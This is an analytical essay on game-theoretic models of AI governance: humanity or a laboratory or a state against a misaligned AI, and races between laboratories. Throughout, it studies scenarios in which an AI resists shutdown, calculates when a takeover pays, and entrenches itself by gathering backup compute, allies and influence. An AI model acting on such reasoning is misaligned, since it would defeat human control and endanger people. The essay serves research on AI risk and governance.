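# Multi-player models of AI governance: laboratories, companies, states and international bodies as separate players

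## Start from the two-player game of humanity against one AI

Multi-player models of AI governance describe how several human actors with different interests deal with one another and with AI systems as AI becomes more capable. The actors are usually laboratories (companies, or parts of companies, that train the most advanced AI models), other companies, states and international bodies. Most multi-player models use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and political scientists have long applied it to price wars, arms races and treaties. It can also be applied to a laboratory that would slow down for safety if its rivals did too, or a state that doubts whether another state will keep an agreement on AI.

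The simplest strategic models of advanced AI have two players, humanity and one AI system whose goals differ from human goals. A unified model treats all humans as one player, while a multi-player model has two or more separate human actors. It makes sense to start with unified models because multi-player models split humanity into several players, and the reader first needs to know what role humanity plays in the argument as a single player.

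### Best replies, equilibria and the attack threshold

A player in a game is a decision-maker that has one set of aims and chooses one move at a time. It can be a person, but modellers also treat a firm or a government as a player when they think its internal disagreements matter little to the problem. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. Often only the order of the numbers matters, so payoffs of 3 and 1 mean that the player prefers the first outcome to the second, but not necessarily that it values the first three times as much.

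Take a sale between two strangers where no court will enforce the bargain. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give it these payoffs, with the buyer's number first in each cell:

| | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer keeps the money** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the move that gives a player the most, given what the others do. If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 3 by paying and 5 by not paying. If the seller keeps the goods, the buyer gets 0 by paying and 1 by not paying. So not paying is the buyer's best reply to both moves. By the same arithmetic, keeping the goods is the seller's best reply whether or not the buyer pays.

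A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own move. The top left cell is not an equilibrium, because either party could go from 3 to 5 by cheating. The two cells where only one party cheats are not equilibria either, because the cheated party could go from 0 to 1 by cheating too. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each party gets 1 although both could have had 3. A promise to behave better would not help, because it would not change the payoffs.

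This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does best by defecting, whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all held back. In work on AI, defecting usually means attacking an opponent or racing a rival.

A small change to the numbers produces a different game. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent yields less than peace does:

| | Hold back | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
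| **Attack** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the best reply to restraint is restraint, and the best reply to attack is still attack. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both players show restraint and get 3 each, and one where both attack and get 1 each. It is usually called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is sometimes also called an assurance game or trust dilemma. Neither player wants to attack a peaceful opponent, so the danger comes from doubt about whether the opponent is peaceful.

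How much doubt is too much? Write *q* for the probability that the other side attacks. In the table above, holding back yields 3 × (1 − *q*) on average, and attacking yields 2 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q*. Attacking is better once *q* passes one half. That figure is the attack threshold: how probable a player must think the other's attack before attacking becomes its own best reply. If peace is worth 4 instead of 3, the threshold rises to two thirds. In general, for a stag hunt,

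threshold = (peace − one-sided attack) ÷ ((peace − one-sided attack) + (mutual attack − being attacked while peaceful)).

The first difference is what a player gives up by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the second is what it loses by staying peaceful when the opponent attacks. In a prisoner's dilemma the first difference is negative, so no level of trust makes restraint the better move.

### The game of attack or ignore

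Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, use these tools to build what is, as far as they know, the first formal game-theoretic model of conflict between humans and human-level AI. The AI in their model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers do not want. It also reasons strategically, so it can predict what humans will do and plan around it. Finally, it is moderately powerful. Humans can simply switch off a weak system and cannot threaten an overwhelmingly strong one, so neither system faces a real strategic choice. A wide range of roughly human-level systems falls between these extremes, with some chance of escaping human control and some risk of being destroyed if they try.

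Each side has two moves, "Attack" and "Ignore". "Attack" means doing anything that would stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. "Ignore" means making no such attempt and pursuing one's own goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker aims at permanent victory, because a limited attack invites a counterattack. For example, an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisal from a much larger coalition.

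Their table has the following payoffs, here with humanity's number first:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humanity ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Later writers repeat these figures correctly. The original lists the AI's payoff first, but the game is symmetric and the order makes no difference.

If the AI attacks, humanity gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring. If the AI ignores, humanity gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring. Attacking is humanity's best reply to either move. The AI faces the same payoffs, so attacking is also its best reply, and mutual attack is the only equilibrium. Attacking is better however much humanity trusts the AI. If humanity puts the probability of an AI attack at *q*, attacking beats ignoring by 2000 − 1000*q*, which is 2000 when humanity is certain the AI will ignore it and 1000 when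 humanity is certain the AI will attack.

In Salib and Goldstein's table, mutual attack produces the lowest total, 2000, compared with 5000 after a one-sided attack and 6000 in peace. The worst result for a single player is to stay peaceful and be attacked, which yields 0. Salib and Goldstein are therefore not quite right when they at one point call mutual conflict the worst result for everyone involved.

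The payoffs also reflect the authors' assumptions about war. A one-sided attack destroys 1000 of the 6000 available, and a mutual one destroys 4000, because two armed sides do more damage than one. Offence has the advantage, so a player under attack does better by attacking too (1000) than by absorbing the blow (0). A successful attacker's payoff rises from 3000 to 5000 because it takes over resources that the loser would have used.

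Salib and Goldstein say that the exact payoffs do not matter, only how they compare. That is true of the equilibrium, but the result depends heavily on one comparison, that attacking a peaceful opponent is better for a player than mutual peace. If that were false for both players, the game would be a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. They acknowledge that one could model the situation that way, or as chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down and a head-on clash is worst for both. They choose the prisoner's dilemma because theorists apply it widely to lawless conflict and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. The second reason makes it a good test of a remedy, but it is not evidence that conflict is the default.

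*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the same contest as an assurance game between one human authority and one AI. The AI earns one unit of reward per period and faces a fixed chance of shutdown each period. It can end that risk by seizing control, at a one-time loss of reward. With a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period, an AI that values the next period's reward at 99 percent of the present one's gains from a takeover if that loss is less than about 48.75 periods of reward. The model assumes that takeovers always succeed, which makes them look more attractive. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by fighting, since humans who foresee the attack will strike first, but that mutual trust can be an equilibrium if the AI would lose by fighting.

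The two models differ most in what the humans prefer. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humanity prefers to shut down even a peaceful AI, with a payoff of 5000 against 3000 for leaving it alone. In Saklakov's, the human authority prefers a cooperative AI to a needless shutdown, but a sufficiently tempted AI is still enough to cause conflict. Whether humans would gain by attacking an AI that leaves them alone depends a good deal on which humans are meant.

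### Why one humanity and one AI

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they simplify by treating humanity as a single player, which they do to isolate the features that matter most. They point out that classic models of war treat nation-states the same way, although a state contains millions of people who disagree.

Their account of law gives some further support for treating humanity as a single player. Under present law, an AI system has no rights or duties and belongs to whoever made it, and the owner may modify or delete it at will. Judges, police officers and, in the last resort, soldiers will by default enforce the law as it stands, because an official who departs from it alone risks penalties and changes little. So if a laboratory decides to shut down an AI and the AI resists, the laboratory can expect the state's help. To the AI, a conflict with one company may therefore look much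 like one with all of humanity.

They defend the assumption of a single AI more strongly, saying it may not be a simplification at all. Millions of copies of one system would act as one decision-maker if they shared the same goals and could coordinate. The first human-level AI might also crowd out investment in others. The argument about copies seems reasonable if both conditions hold. The crowding-out argument is harder to reconcile with the paper's opening, in which several companies are racing to build such systems. The paper leaves open how to count AI systems in general.

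### Contract and property rights as the way out

Threatening a misaligned AI with punishment does little to deter it in this game, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask whether giving the AI rights could work instead.

A right not to be deleted is fragile. Suppose it transfers some amount from humans to the AI when humans exploit the AI and the AI obeys, an outcome that would otherwise give humans 5000 and the AI 0. The transfer must exceed 1000, or the AI prefers to fight. It must also stay below 2000, or humans no longer gain by exploiting the AI, and if they leave it alone instead, the AI does better by attacking them. A transfer of 1500 works. But if a one-sided attack had originally been worth 3999 instead of 5000, the upper limit would fall to 999 and no transfer could satisfy both conditions. Humans would also be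 tempted to withdraw the right because it takes something from them every day, and the AI would know this.

Their own proposal is to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because a breach might leave no courts. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. With enforcement, the buyer and seller in the earlier table each do best by keeping the bargain, and both gain 3 from each exchange. An all-out attack happens once, but exchanges can continue indefinitely, and after 1,667 of them each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

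The result is a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein recognise, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. At 1,667 exchanges, peace beats a one-sided attack by a single unit and the attack threshold is 1 in 1001, so a suspicion of 0.1 percent is enough to make attack the better move. At 2,000 exchanges, peace is worth 6000 and the threshold is one half. At 5,000 exchanges, the threshold is about 91 percent. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to grow far beyond the break-even point, and their case depends on that growth. They also recommend granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak and humans give something up by doing so, because a sacrifice is better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise.

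The remedy depends on two conditions. First, trade must have no known last round. Salib and Goldstein fix an attacker's total at 5000 however late the attack comes, as if it forfeited everything it had earned from trade. An attacker that kept its earnings would weigh an attack only against the exchanges still ahead. Second, humans must have something to sell. Even an AI that is better than humans at every task may hire them if its scarcest resource is one that humans do not need. An AI short of specialised chips could pay people to maintain its servers, but one short of energy would do better to take the power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark."

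### Who gains from a shutdown, and who bears the risk

Salib and Goldstein justify humanity's payoffs mostly with reasons that apply to a company. A laboratory owns all of its AI's time, so it loses any time the AI spends on its own goals. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that overlaps by 80 percent. Software companies routinely retire old versions of their products, but this model counts doing so as an attack. Salib and Goldstein also mention that a misaligned AI might try to escape to its owner's competitor in return for resources or a little freedom, which would be impossible if humanity were one player.

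An AI trying to survive a shutdown has reason to attack anyone who would help the laboratory, "possibly all of humanity." Salib and Goldstein conclude that the laboratory keeps the benefits of shutting an AI down, while "the risks are mostly externalized" onto people who had no part in the decision.

A laboratory's interest can differ greatly from humanity's, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a laboratory gains 100 by replacing a misaligned AI, that the attempt has a one-in-ten chance of provoking retaliation, and that retaliation would cause total losses of 10,000, of which the laboratory would bear 1 percent. The laboratory's expected loss from retaliation is 10, so it expects a net gain of 90. Humanity as a whole, including the laboratory, has an expected loss of 1000 and the same gain of 100, for a net loss of 900. Humanity acting as a single player would therefore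 leave this AI running, but under present law the decision belongs to the laboratory, which would shut it down.

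## Decide which human actor the AI faces

The laboratory that owns an AI is only one of the human actors the AI may face. Another company may own the laboratory or sell it computing power, a state may regulate or seize it, and an international body may one day inspect it. A modeller has to choose among them because they want different things, stand to lose different amounts and can make different moves.

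| Actor | What it wants | What it loses in a catastrophe | Moves only it can make | Limits on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory** | Revenue, a lead over rivals, survival as a firm | At most the firm's value, and its people's lives if the harm reaches them | Train, retrain, release or delete its own AI | Needs outside money, chips and power; rivals may overtake it; the state can overrule it |
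| **Owner or supplier company** | A return on its stake, or sales of chips and computing time | Its stake or a large customer, and its other business if the harm spreads | An owner can replace the laboratory's managers; a supplier can stop deliveries or switch off rented machines | Contracts; other investors or suppliers may step in; it sees little of what the AI does |
| **State** | Security, growth, authority at home, strength against rival states | Citizens, infrastructure and authority, possibly its existence | Make law, seize property, use force | Acts slowly; has little reach abroad; cannot bind its successors |
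| **International body** | To carry out its mandate and keep its members | Little of its own, since its members bear the harm | Inspect or certify on behalf of many states at once | Needs its members' consent and money; cannot compel a state that refuses |

One actor can fit more than one row. A large technology company may train AI systems, own the data centres and rent computing time to other laboratories, and a state may run its own laboratory.

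The limits matter most when a player has to make a promise. Suppose a government guarantees an AI a share of computing power for twenty years. Budget votes, court rulings, elections and emergency powers each give a later government a legal way to break the guarantee. If five governments hold office in that time, and each has a 90 percent chance of honouring it, the chance that all five do so is only 59 percent, so an AI may not be able to rely on the promise for decades. States can also be too slow for an emergency. Salib and Goldstein expect coordinated changes to the law to be so slow and costly that they are unlikely to come when they are needed.

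### When to split a player

A modeller could keep splitting these actors almost indefinitely, since a state contains ministries and a laboratory contains teams. It is reasonable to treat two parts of an actor as separate players if they would choose different best replies to the same move by the AI and each could carry out its choice without the other's consent. This test is roughly the reverse of Salib and Goldstein's condition for counting many copies of an AI as one decision-maker, which is that the copies share goals and can coordinate.

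A laboratory's managers and its safety team may disagree about whether to keep a suspicious AI running, but if the team has no power to stop it, the laboratory is still one player, and the team matters only through what it can persuade the managers to believe. The laboratory's cloud supplier is a separate player because it may prefer to switch the machines off when the laboratory prefers to leave them on, and it can do so alone. It cannot keep the AI running alone, however, so a modeller has to check for each move whether an actor can make it independently.

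Two actors with identical payoffs can still be separate players if their beliefs differ. In a stag hunt where those payoffs favor attacking once the chance of an AI attack exceeds one half, a ministry that puts the chance at 30 percent will hold back, and one that puts it at 60 percent will strike. The AI faces two players if either ministry can strike on its own.

The test also identifies moves that only a unified humanity could make. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, discuss a stag hunt proposed by Wolfhart Totschnig in 2025. In Totschnig's model, humanity does best to surrender before the AI moves if the AI is likely enough to have cooperative motives. Mossakowski and Grass object that the choice between attack and surrender leaves out ways people could show an AI that they are willing to cooperate.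 Another problem is that no actor in the table above can surrender for everyone. Even if a laboratory gave up its power to delete the AI, a government could still cut off the electricity.

Salib and Goldstein say in a note to their article that their model is mainly about decisions below the national level, where ordinary law applies. The "humans" in it are therefore closer to a laboratory backed by the police than to humanity as a whole.

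### The share of harm an actor bears

A laboratory's interest can differ from humanity's over deploying an AI as well as over shutting one down. Suppose that the laboratory gains 10 from deployment, and that the system has a 5 percent chance of causing harm worth 1000. The laboratory bears 2 percent of any harm, or 20. It therefore expects to lose 1, and it deploys. Society expects to lose 50 for the same gain of 10, and would not. (The numbers are invented, as are the variations on them below.)

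In general, the laboratory deploys when

gain > probability of harm × size of harm × share it bears.

With these figures, the laboratory would hold back only if it bore more than 20 percent of the harm or if the probability of harm rose above 50 percent. Society would want it to stop at a probability of 1 percent. Between 1 and 50 percent, the two disagree about deployment even if they agree about the risk, so better risk estimates would not settle the dispute.

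Outsiders can also benefit from the system. If customers gain 30 on top of the laboratory's 10, society still loses on balance, but if they gain 60, society is better off with the system deployed. A modeller who counts only the harm to outsiders will make laboratories look more reckless than they are.

Making the laboratory liable for the harm raises its share of the loss, but it cannot pay more than it owns. If it is worth 100, its expected loss cannot exceed 5, so it deploys even if it is liable for all the harm. Liability would stop it only if it were worth at least 200.

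Putting a state in charge narrows the gap but may not close it. A state whose citizens would suffer a quarter of the harm expects to lose 12.5 and holds back, but one whose citizens would suffer a tenth expects to lose 5 and goes ahead.

The figure of 2 percent is better suited to a disaster that the laboratory survives than to one that kills everyone. In an extinction, the laboratory's leaders would die too. Their deaths would be a tiny share of the total harm, but most people value their own lives far above a year's profit. So a model of extinction risk needs some other reason for a laboratory to go ahead, such as optimism about the odds or a belief that a rival will deploy anyway.

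### How dependence changes the game

*From Conflict to Coexistence* is the fullest attempt to replace "humanity" with particular actors. Michael Batell posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025 as an unfinished draft. It starts from Salib and Goldstein's payoff table, in which each player either attacks or ignores the other, and keeps most of their assumptions. The players move once and at the same time, know each other's payoffs and care only about their own, and striking first gives an advantage. Batell then varies how much the players need each other, who the human player is and which moves the players can make.

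The first case is dependence, with humanity still a single player. In a moderately integrated economy, the AI manages supply chains and helps run the energy grid, while people still control power plants and data centres. Each cell here and below lists the human player's payoff first.

| Moderate integration | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity attacks** | 500, 500 | 3000, 0 |
| **Humanity ignores** | 0, 4000 | 3500, 3500 |

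Humanity now prefers to leave a peaceful AI alone, because shutting it down would reduce production too much. The AI still gets 4000 by attacking a peaceful humanity and 3500 by leaving it in peace, so attacking is its best choice whatever humanity does. Humanity can predict this and therefore attacks too. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, as in Salib and Goldstein's game, but each side now gets 500 instead of 1000. On these numbers, moderate integration makes the war more destructive without preventing it.

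In a deeply integrated economy, the AI relies on people to maintain and expand its data centres and extract raw materials, and people have grown much richer through the AI.

| Deep integration | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity attacks** | 500, 500 | 2000, 0 |
| **Humanity ignores** | 0, 3000 | 4000, 4000 |

Each side now prefers peace if it expects peace, so the game is a stag hunt. The decisive change is that peace is now worth more to the AI than a successful attack. Humanity's attack threshold is 80 percent and the AI's is 67 percent.

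Peace still requires each side to trust that the other will hold back, and Batell suggests that an AI might be unusually good at earning that trust. It could rewrite its own code so that it cannot harm people who leave it alone, and prove cryptographically that it had done so. Nobody can yet do this for an advanced AI. Even if an AI could, a state that cannot bind its future governments would be unable to offer an equally strong commitment in return.

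### A laboratory and its own AI

Batell next replaces humanity with the laboratory that built the AI. The laboratory most fears bankruptcy or defeat by a rival. At an early stage, the AI needs the laboratory's specialised machines, technicians, money and legitimacy. If the AI destroyed the laboratory, a rival might build another AI able to neutralise it. The laboratory would lose ground to rivals if it shut its AI down.

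| Early stage | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory attacks** | 500, 200 | 2000, 0 |
| **Laboratory ignores** | 0, 1500 | 4000, 4000 |

This is another stag hunt. The laboratory should leave the AI alone unless it thinks the AI is more than 80 percent likely to attack, and the AI should leave the laboratory alone unless it thinks the laboratory is more than about 93 percent likely to attack.

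The laboratory's four payoffs are the same as humanity's under deep integration, and only the AI's payoffs have changed. The payoffs therefore do not support the conclusion that a laboratory is a safer opponent for an AI than humanity would be. Batell writes that a laboratory's incentives "differ markedly" from humanity's, but the payoff table does not reflect this difference. The dependence between the two sides turns the original prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and it would do so even if the human player were still humanity.

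Adding the harm to outsiders separates society's interests from the laboratory's. Suppose people outside the laboratory lose 5,000 in an all-out conflict and 10,000 if the AI attacks unopposed. For society, mutual attack is then worth −4,500 and an unanswered attack −10,000, and the probability of attack above which a shutdown is justified drops from 80 percent to 27 percent. A laboratory that puts the chance of an attack at one half would leave the AI running when society would want it off. With other numbers, the laboratory is too quick to attempt a shutdown. If outsiders lose 7,000 in an all-out conflict and only 5,000 when the AI wins unopposed, society would never want a shutdown, however likely an attack, but the laboratory would still attempt one above 80 percent. Salib and Goldstein's complaint that laboratories push the risks of a shutdown onto others fits this second case. Whether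 a laboratory is too quick or too slow to attempt a shutdown depends on whether outsiders would lose more from an all-out conflict or from an unopposed attack.

At a later stage, the AI has spread across several computer systems, can maintain itself, and has found outside partners and resources of its own.

| Later stage | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory attacks** | 800, 800 | 2000, 0 |
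| **Laboratory ignores** | 0, 5000 | 4000, 4000 |

A successful attack now gives the AI 5000 instead of 1500, more than it gets from peace. Attacking is its best reply whether the laboratory attacks or stays peaceful. The laboratory would still prefer peace if the AI were peaceful, but it knows the AI will attack, so it attacks too. The only equilibrium is mutual conflict, with a payoff of 800 each.

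Batell concludes that the AI's early dependence makes cooperation possible temporarily and that a laboratory's own incentives cannot sustain it. The table's payoffs allow slightly more scope for cooperation than this suggests. If value can be transferred without loss, the laboratory could give the AI more than 1000 but less than 2000 of its gains from peace, and both would then prefer peace to attacking a peaceful opponent. With a transfer of 1500, the laboratory gets 2500 from peace and the AI gets 5500. Each side's attack threshold is then only about 38 percent, so the peace would be much less stable than at the early stage. It would also depend on a promise that the laboratory, or its next owner, might want to break.

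A more serious problem with treating the stages as separate games is that both sides can foresee the later one. Suppose the later stage ends in conflict, and let *w* be the early stage's share of the total value at stake. Early peace is then worth 4000*w* + 800(1 − *w*) to each side, rather than 4000. The laboratory could get 2000 by attacking at once, so it prefers peace only if *w* is above 37.5 percent. At 20 percent, early peace is worth only 1440. The laboratory would get 2000 by attacking a peaceful AI, and the AI would get 1500 by attacking a peaceful laboratory, so both do better by attacking. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, and the two sides fight in the early stage instead of cooperating.

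Mossakowski and Grass argue that Totschnig's model, a game with one turn for each player, is too simple for relations between people and advanced AI, an objection that also applies to Batell's games. They hope that a longer relationship would give people time to show goodwill. It might, but the calculation shows that a longer view can also give each side a reason to attack while it still can. Mossakowski and Grass propose giving AI systems more autonomy gradually, through negotiation, and acknowledge that how to do this between a technology company and its models is an open problem.

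### A state and its AI

In Batell's next game, a great power has taken control of its laboratories in something like a new Manhattan Project. The AI works in defence, intelligence, economic planning and infrastructure, and depends on the state for electricity, hardware and skilled people.

| State | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **State attacks** | 1000, 700 | 1500, 200 |
| **State ignores** | 400, 1800 | 3500, 3600 |

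A state that shuts down a peaceful AI wrecks systems it relies on, so it gets only 1500. An AI that defeats a peaceful state gets 1800, because its cooling systems and power supply begin to fail once nobody maintains them. Each prefers peace if it expects the other to be peaceful, and the game is again a stag hunt.

Batell also calculates a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses its move at random, with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent between attacking and ignoring. If the AI attacks with probability *q*, the state's expected payoff is 1500 − 500*q* from attacking and 3500 − 3100*q* from ignoring. These are equal when *q* is 10/13, or about 77 percent. The same calculation for the AI gives a 78 percent probability that the state attacks, or 77 percent with Batell's later change to the AI's payoff for peace, from 3600 to 3500. Batell infers that rational players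 would attack roughly 77 to 78 percent of the time, which would show "a strong bias toward conflict".

This gets the meaning of the 77 percent backwards. It is the state's attack threshold, so the state's best reply is peace whenever it thinks an AI attack is less likely than that. A state that has no idea what the AI will do, and so puts the chance of attack at one half, expects a payoff of 1950 from ignoring the AI and 1250 from attacking it. An equally uncertain AI expects 1900 and 1250. Because both thresholds are well above one half, peace is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the one that players settle on when they are very unsure of each other. Batell mistakenly applies that term to mutual attack.

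If the AI's payoff for peace rises from 3600 to 10,000 and nothing else changes, the state's probability of attacking in the mixed equilibrium rises to 94 percent. This figure is how sure the AI must be of an attack before it gives up on peace. Batell mistakenly reads it as how often the state would attack, which implies that the state becomes more aggressive when the AI has much more to gain from peace, even though the state's own payoffs have not changed.

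A real state could still end up at war with its AI, because a frightened government could well put the chance of an attack at 80 percent. The threshold is high partly because Batell assigns a fairly high payoff to an unanswered AI attack. He describes it as a collapse of critical services, communications and command, but gives the state 400 for it, only 600 less than for mutual attack. If the state valued that outcome at −9,000, its threshold would be 17 percent. The game would still be a stag hunt with the same two equilibria, but a government with moderate fears would strike first. Anyone who builds such a table should therefore take more care over the size of the worst payoff than over its rank.

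Rival states affect this game only through the payoffs, because a state that wrecks its own AI falls behind them. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) give these rivals a larger role in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND analysis. They argue that building a world in which people and AI can coexist first requires enough stability among competing actors. If they are right, a state cannot put off dealing with other states until it has settled its relations with its AI.

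### A third move for each side

The moves "attack" and "ignore" leave out most of what governments do. Batell's last game adds a move for each player. The state can choose "managed integration", in which it gives the AI more and more computing power in return for good behaviour, and a minority voice in politics, perhaps 15 percent of the seats in the legislature. It also designs power plants and data centres to need human workers, and runs joint research and defence projects with the AI. The AI can choose "strategic entrenchment", in which it makes itself useful in the armed forces, finance and logistics while collecting influence, backup computing power and political allies, until removing it would do too much damage.

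| | AI attacks | AI ignores | AI entrenches itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State attacks** | 500, 500 | 1500, 0 | 1000, 500 |
| **State ignores** | 0, 3000 | 4000, 4000 | 4100, 4500 |
| **State manages integration** | 500, 2500 | 4500, 4200 | 4800, 4800 |

Whatever the other does, the state gets more from managed integration than from ignoring the AI, and the AI gets more from entrenching itself than from ignoring the state, so neither will ignore the other. Among the remaining moves, managed integration and entrenchment are the best replies to each other, and together they give each side 4800. Batell calls this the unique pure equilibrium, meaning the only one in which neither side chooses at random.

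Mutual attack is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither side gains by abandoning it alone. If the AI attacks, the state gets 500 whether it attacks or manages integration. If the state attacks, the AI gets 500 whether it attacks or entrenches itself. In Batell's defence, this equilibrium is very fragile. If either side sees any chance that the other will choose its new move instead of attacking, it does better to choose its own new move too.

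But that fragility comes from two exact ties. A state that has given computing power and legislative seats to its AI gets the same payoff of 500 from a surprise attack as a state that was already fighting, which is hard to believe.

The ties also arise from changes to the old payoffs, which Batell does not mention. The larger table keeps only one of the state game's eight payoffs, the state's 1500 for attacking a peaceful AI, although the post presents the table as an expansion of that game and explains the new cells by comparing them with the old ones. The payoffs for mutual attack fall from 1000 and 700 to 500 each, the AI's payoff for attacking a peaceful state rises from 1800 to 3000, and the payoffs for peace rise to 4000 each. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the new moves and how much from the new payoffs.

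Restoring the old payoffs while keeping the new cells unchanged separates them. The state then gets 1000 by answering an attack with an attack and 500 by managing integration. The AI gets 700 by fighting back and 500 by entrenching itself. Mutual attack is therefore an equilibrium, and either side would do strictly worse by abandoning it alone. The attack thresholds are 88 percent for the state and 92 percent for the AI, compared with 77 and 78 percent in the game with two moves. The AI's 2500 for attacking a state that manages integration would look too high, since attacking an unprepared state yields only 1800, and lowering it would raise the AI's threshold further. The new moves therefore seem to make peace more stable, but the danger of mutual fear remains.

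Entrenchment includes backup computing power and outside allies, which are nearly the same things that made conflict certain in the later-stage laboratory game. In that game, independence raised the AI's payoff for a successful attack to 5000. In this one, an AI can build up the same independence without changing its payoff for an attack, because the game ends after one turn. If entrenchment today made an attack worth 5000 tomorrow, the AI would prefer attacking to the peaceful outcome, which gives it 4800.

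Some of the AI's new allies would be factions within the government. That part of the plan works only if the factions would respond differently to a threat from the AI and at least one can block a strike that another wants. A state divided in this way fails the test for being one player. Batell planned three larger games: one among a government, a laboratory and an AI; one that added an international organisation; and one between two states and two AIs. The draft contains only their titles.

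## Model competing laboratories

A laboratory deciding how much risk to take with an AI system also has to consider other laboratories. Researchers have modelled races between AI developers since 2013. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's model, most of these models split the human side into several developers and do not treat the AI as a player, including it only as a probability of disaster.

### Trading safety for speed

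*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

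The number μ sets how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. A team gains one point by giving up all its safety. If μ is 10, that point rarely changes who wins, but if μ is 0.5, it can overturn any lead.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

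Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra chance is worth ε*se*/μ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now less safe. That costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

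*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), with a maximum of 1.

More teams mean less safety because a team that will probably lose gives up little by promising itself a riskier victory.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1, so only weak teams need to skimp on safety.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its safety level Δ below the leader's level, *s*. Its payoff would then be *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader lowers its safety level to Δ/*e*, or keeps it at 1 if Δ is at least *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

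Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk. With μ = 4 and *e* = 1, the figures are:

| Probability of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability** | 0% | 20% |
| **Each team knows its own** | 8% | 33% |
| **Every team knows all of them** | 23% | 45% |

The risks in the last row are high because the leader cuts corners whenever its lead is less than one point. That happens in 44 percent of races between two teams and 76 percent of races between five. Halving the enmity lowers these risks to 12 and 27 percent.

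Adding teams can make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in this case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. In the other two cases, adding teams never reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

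In the 2013 model, a team's lowest possible payoff is 0, and it never gains by staying out of the race. The model therefore cannot explain why a firm would race if it expected success to leave it worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) address that question in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call doom.

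The three economists find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them; below it, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda said that firms race "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

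Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 300, and is otherwise worth 100 to the firm that builds it. Building it is then worth 70 − 90 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not try. But if a rival is already racing, a firm that stays out expects to lose 90. If it joins, it has an even chance of building AGI first and expects to lose only 35 − 90 = −55, so it joins, even though both firms would prefer that nobody raced.

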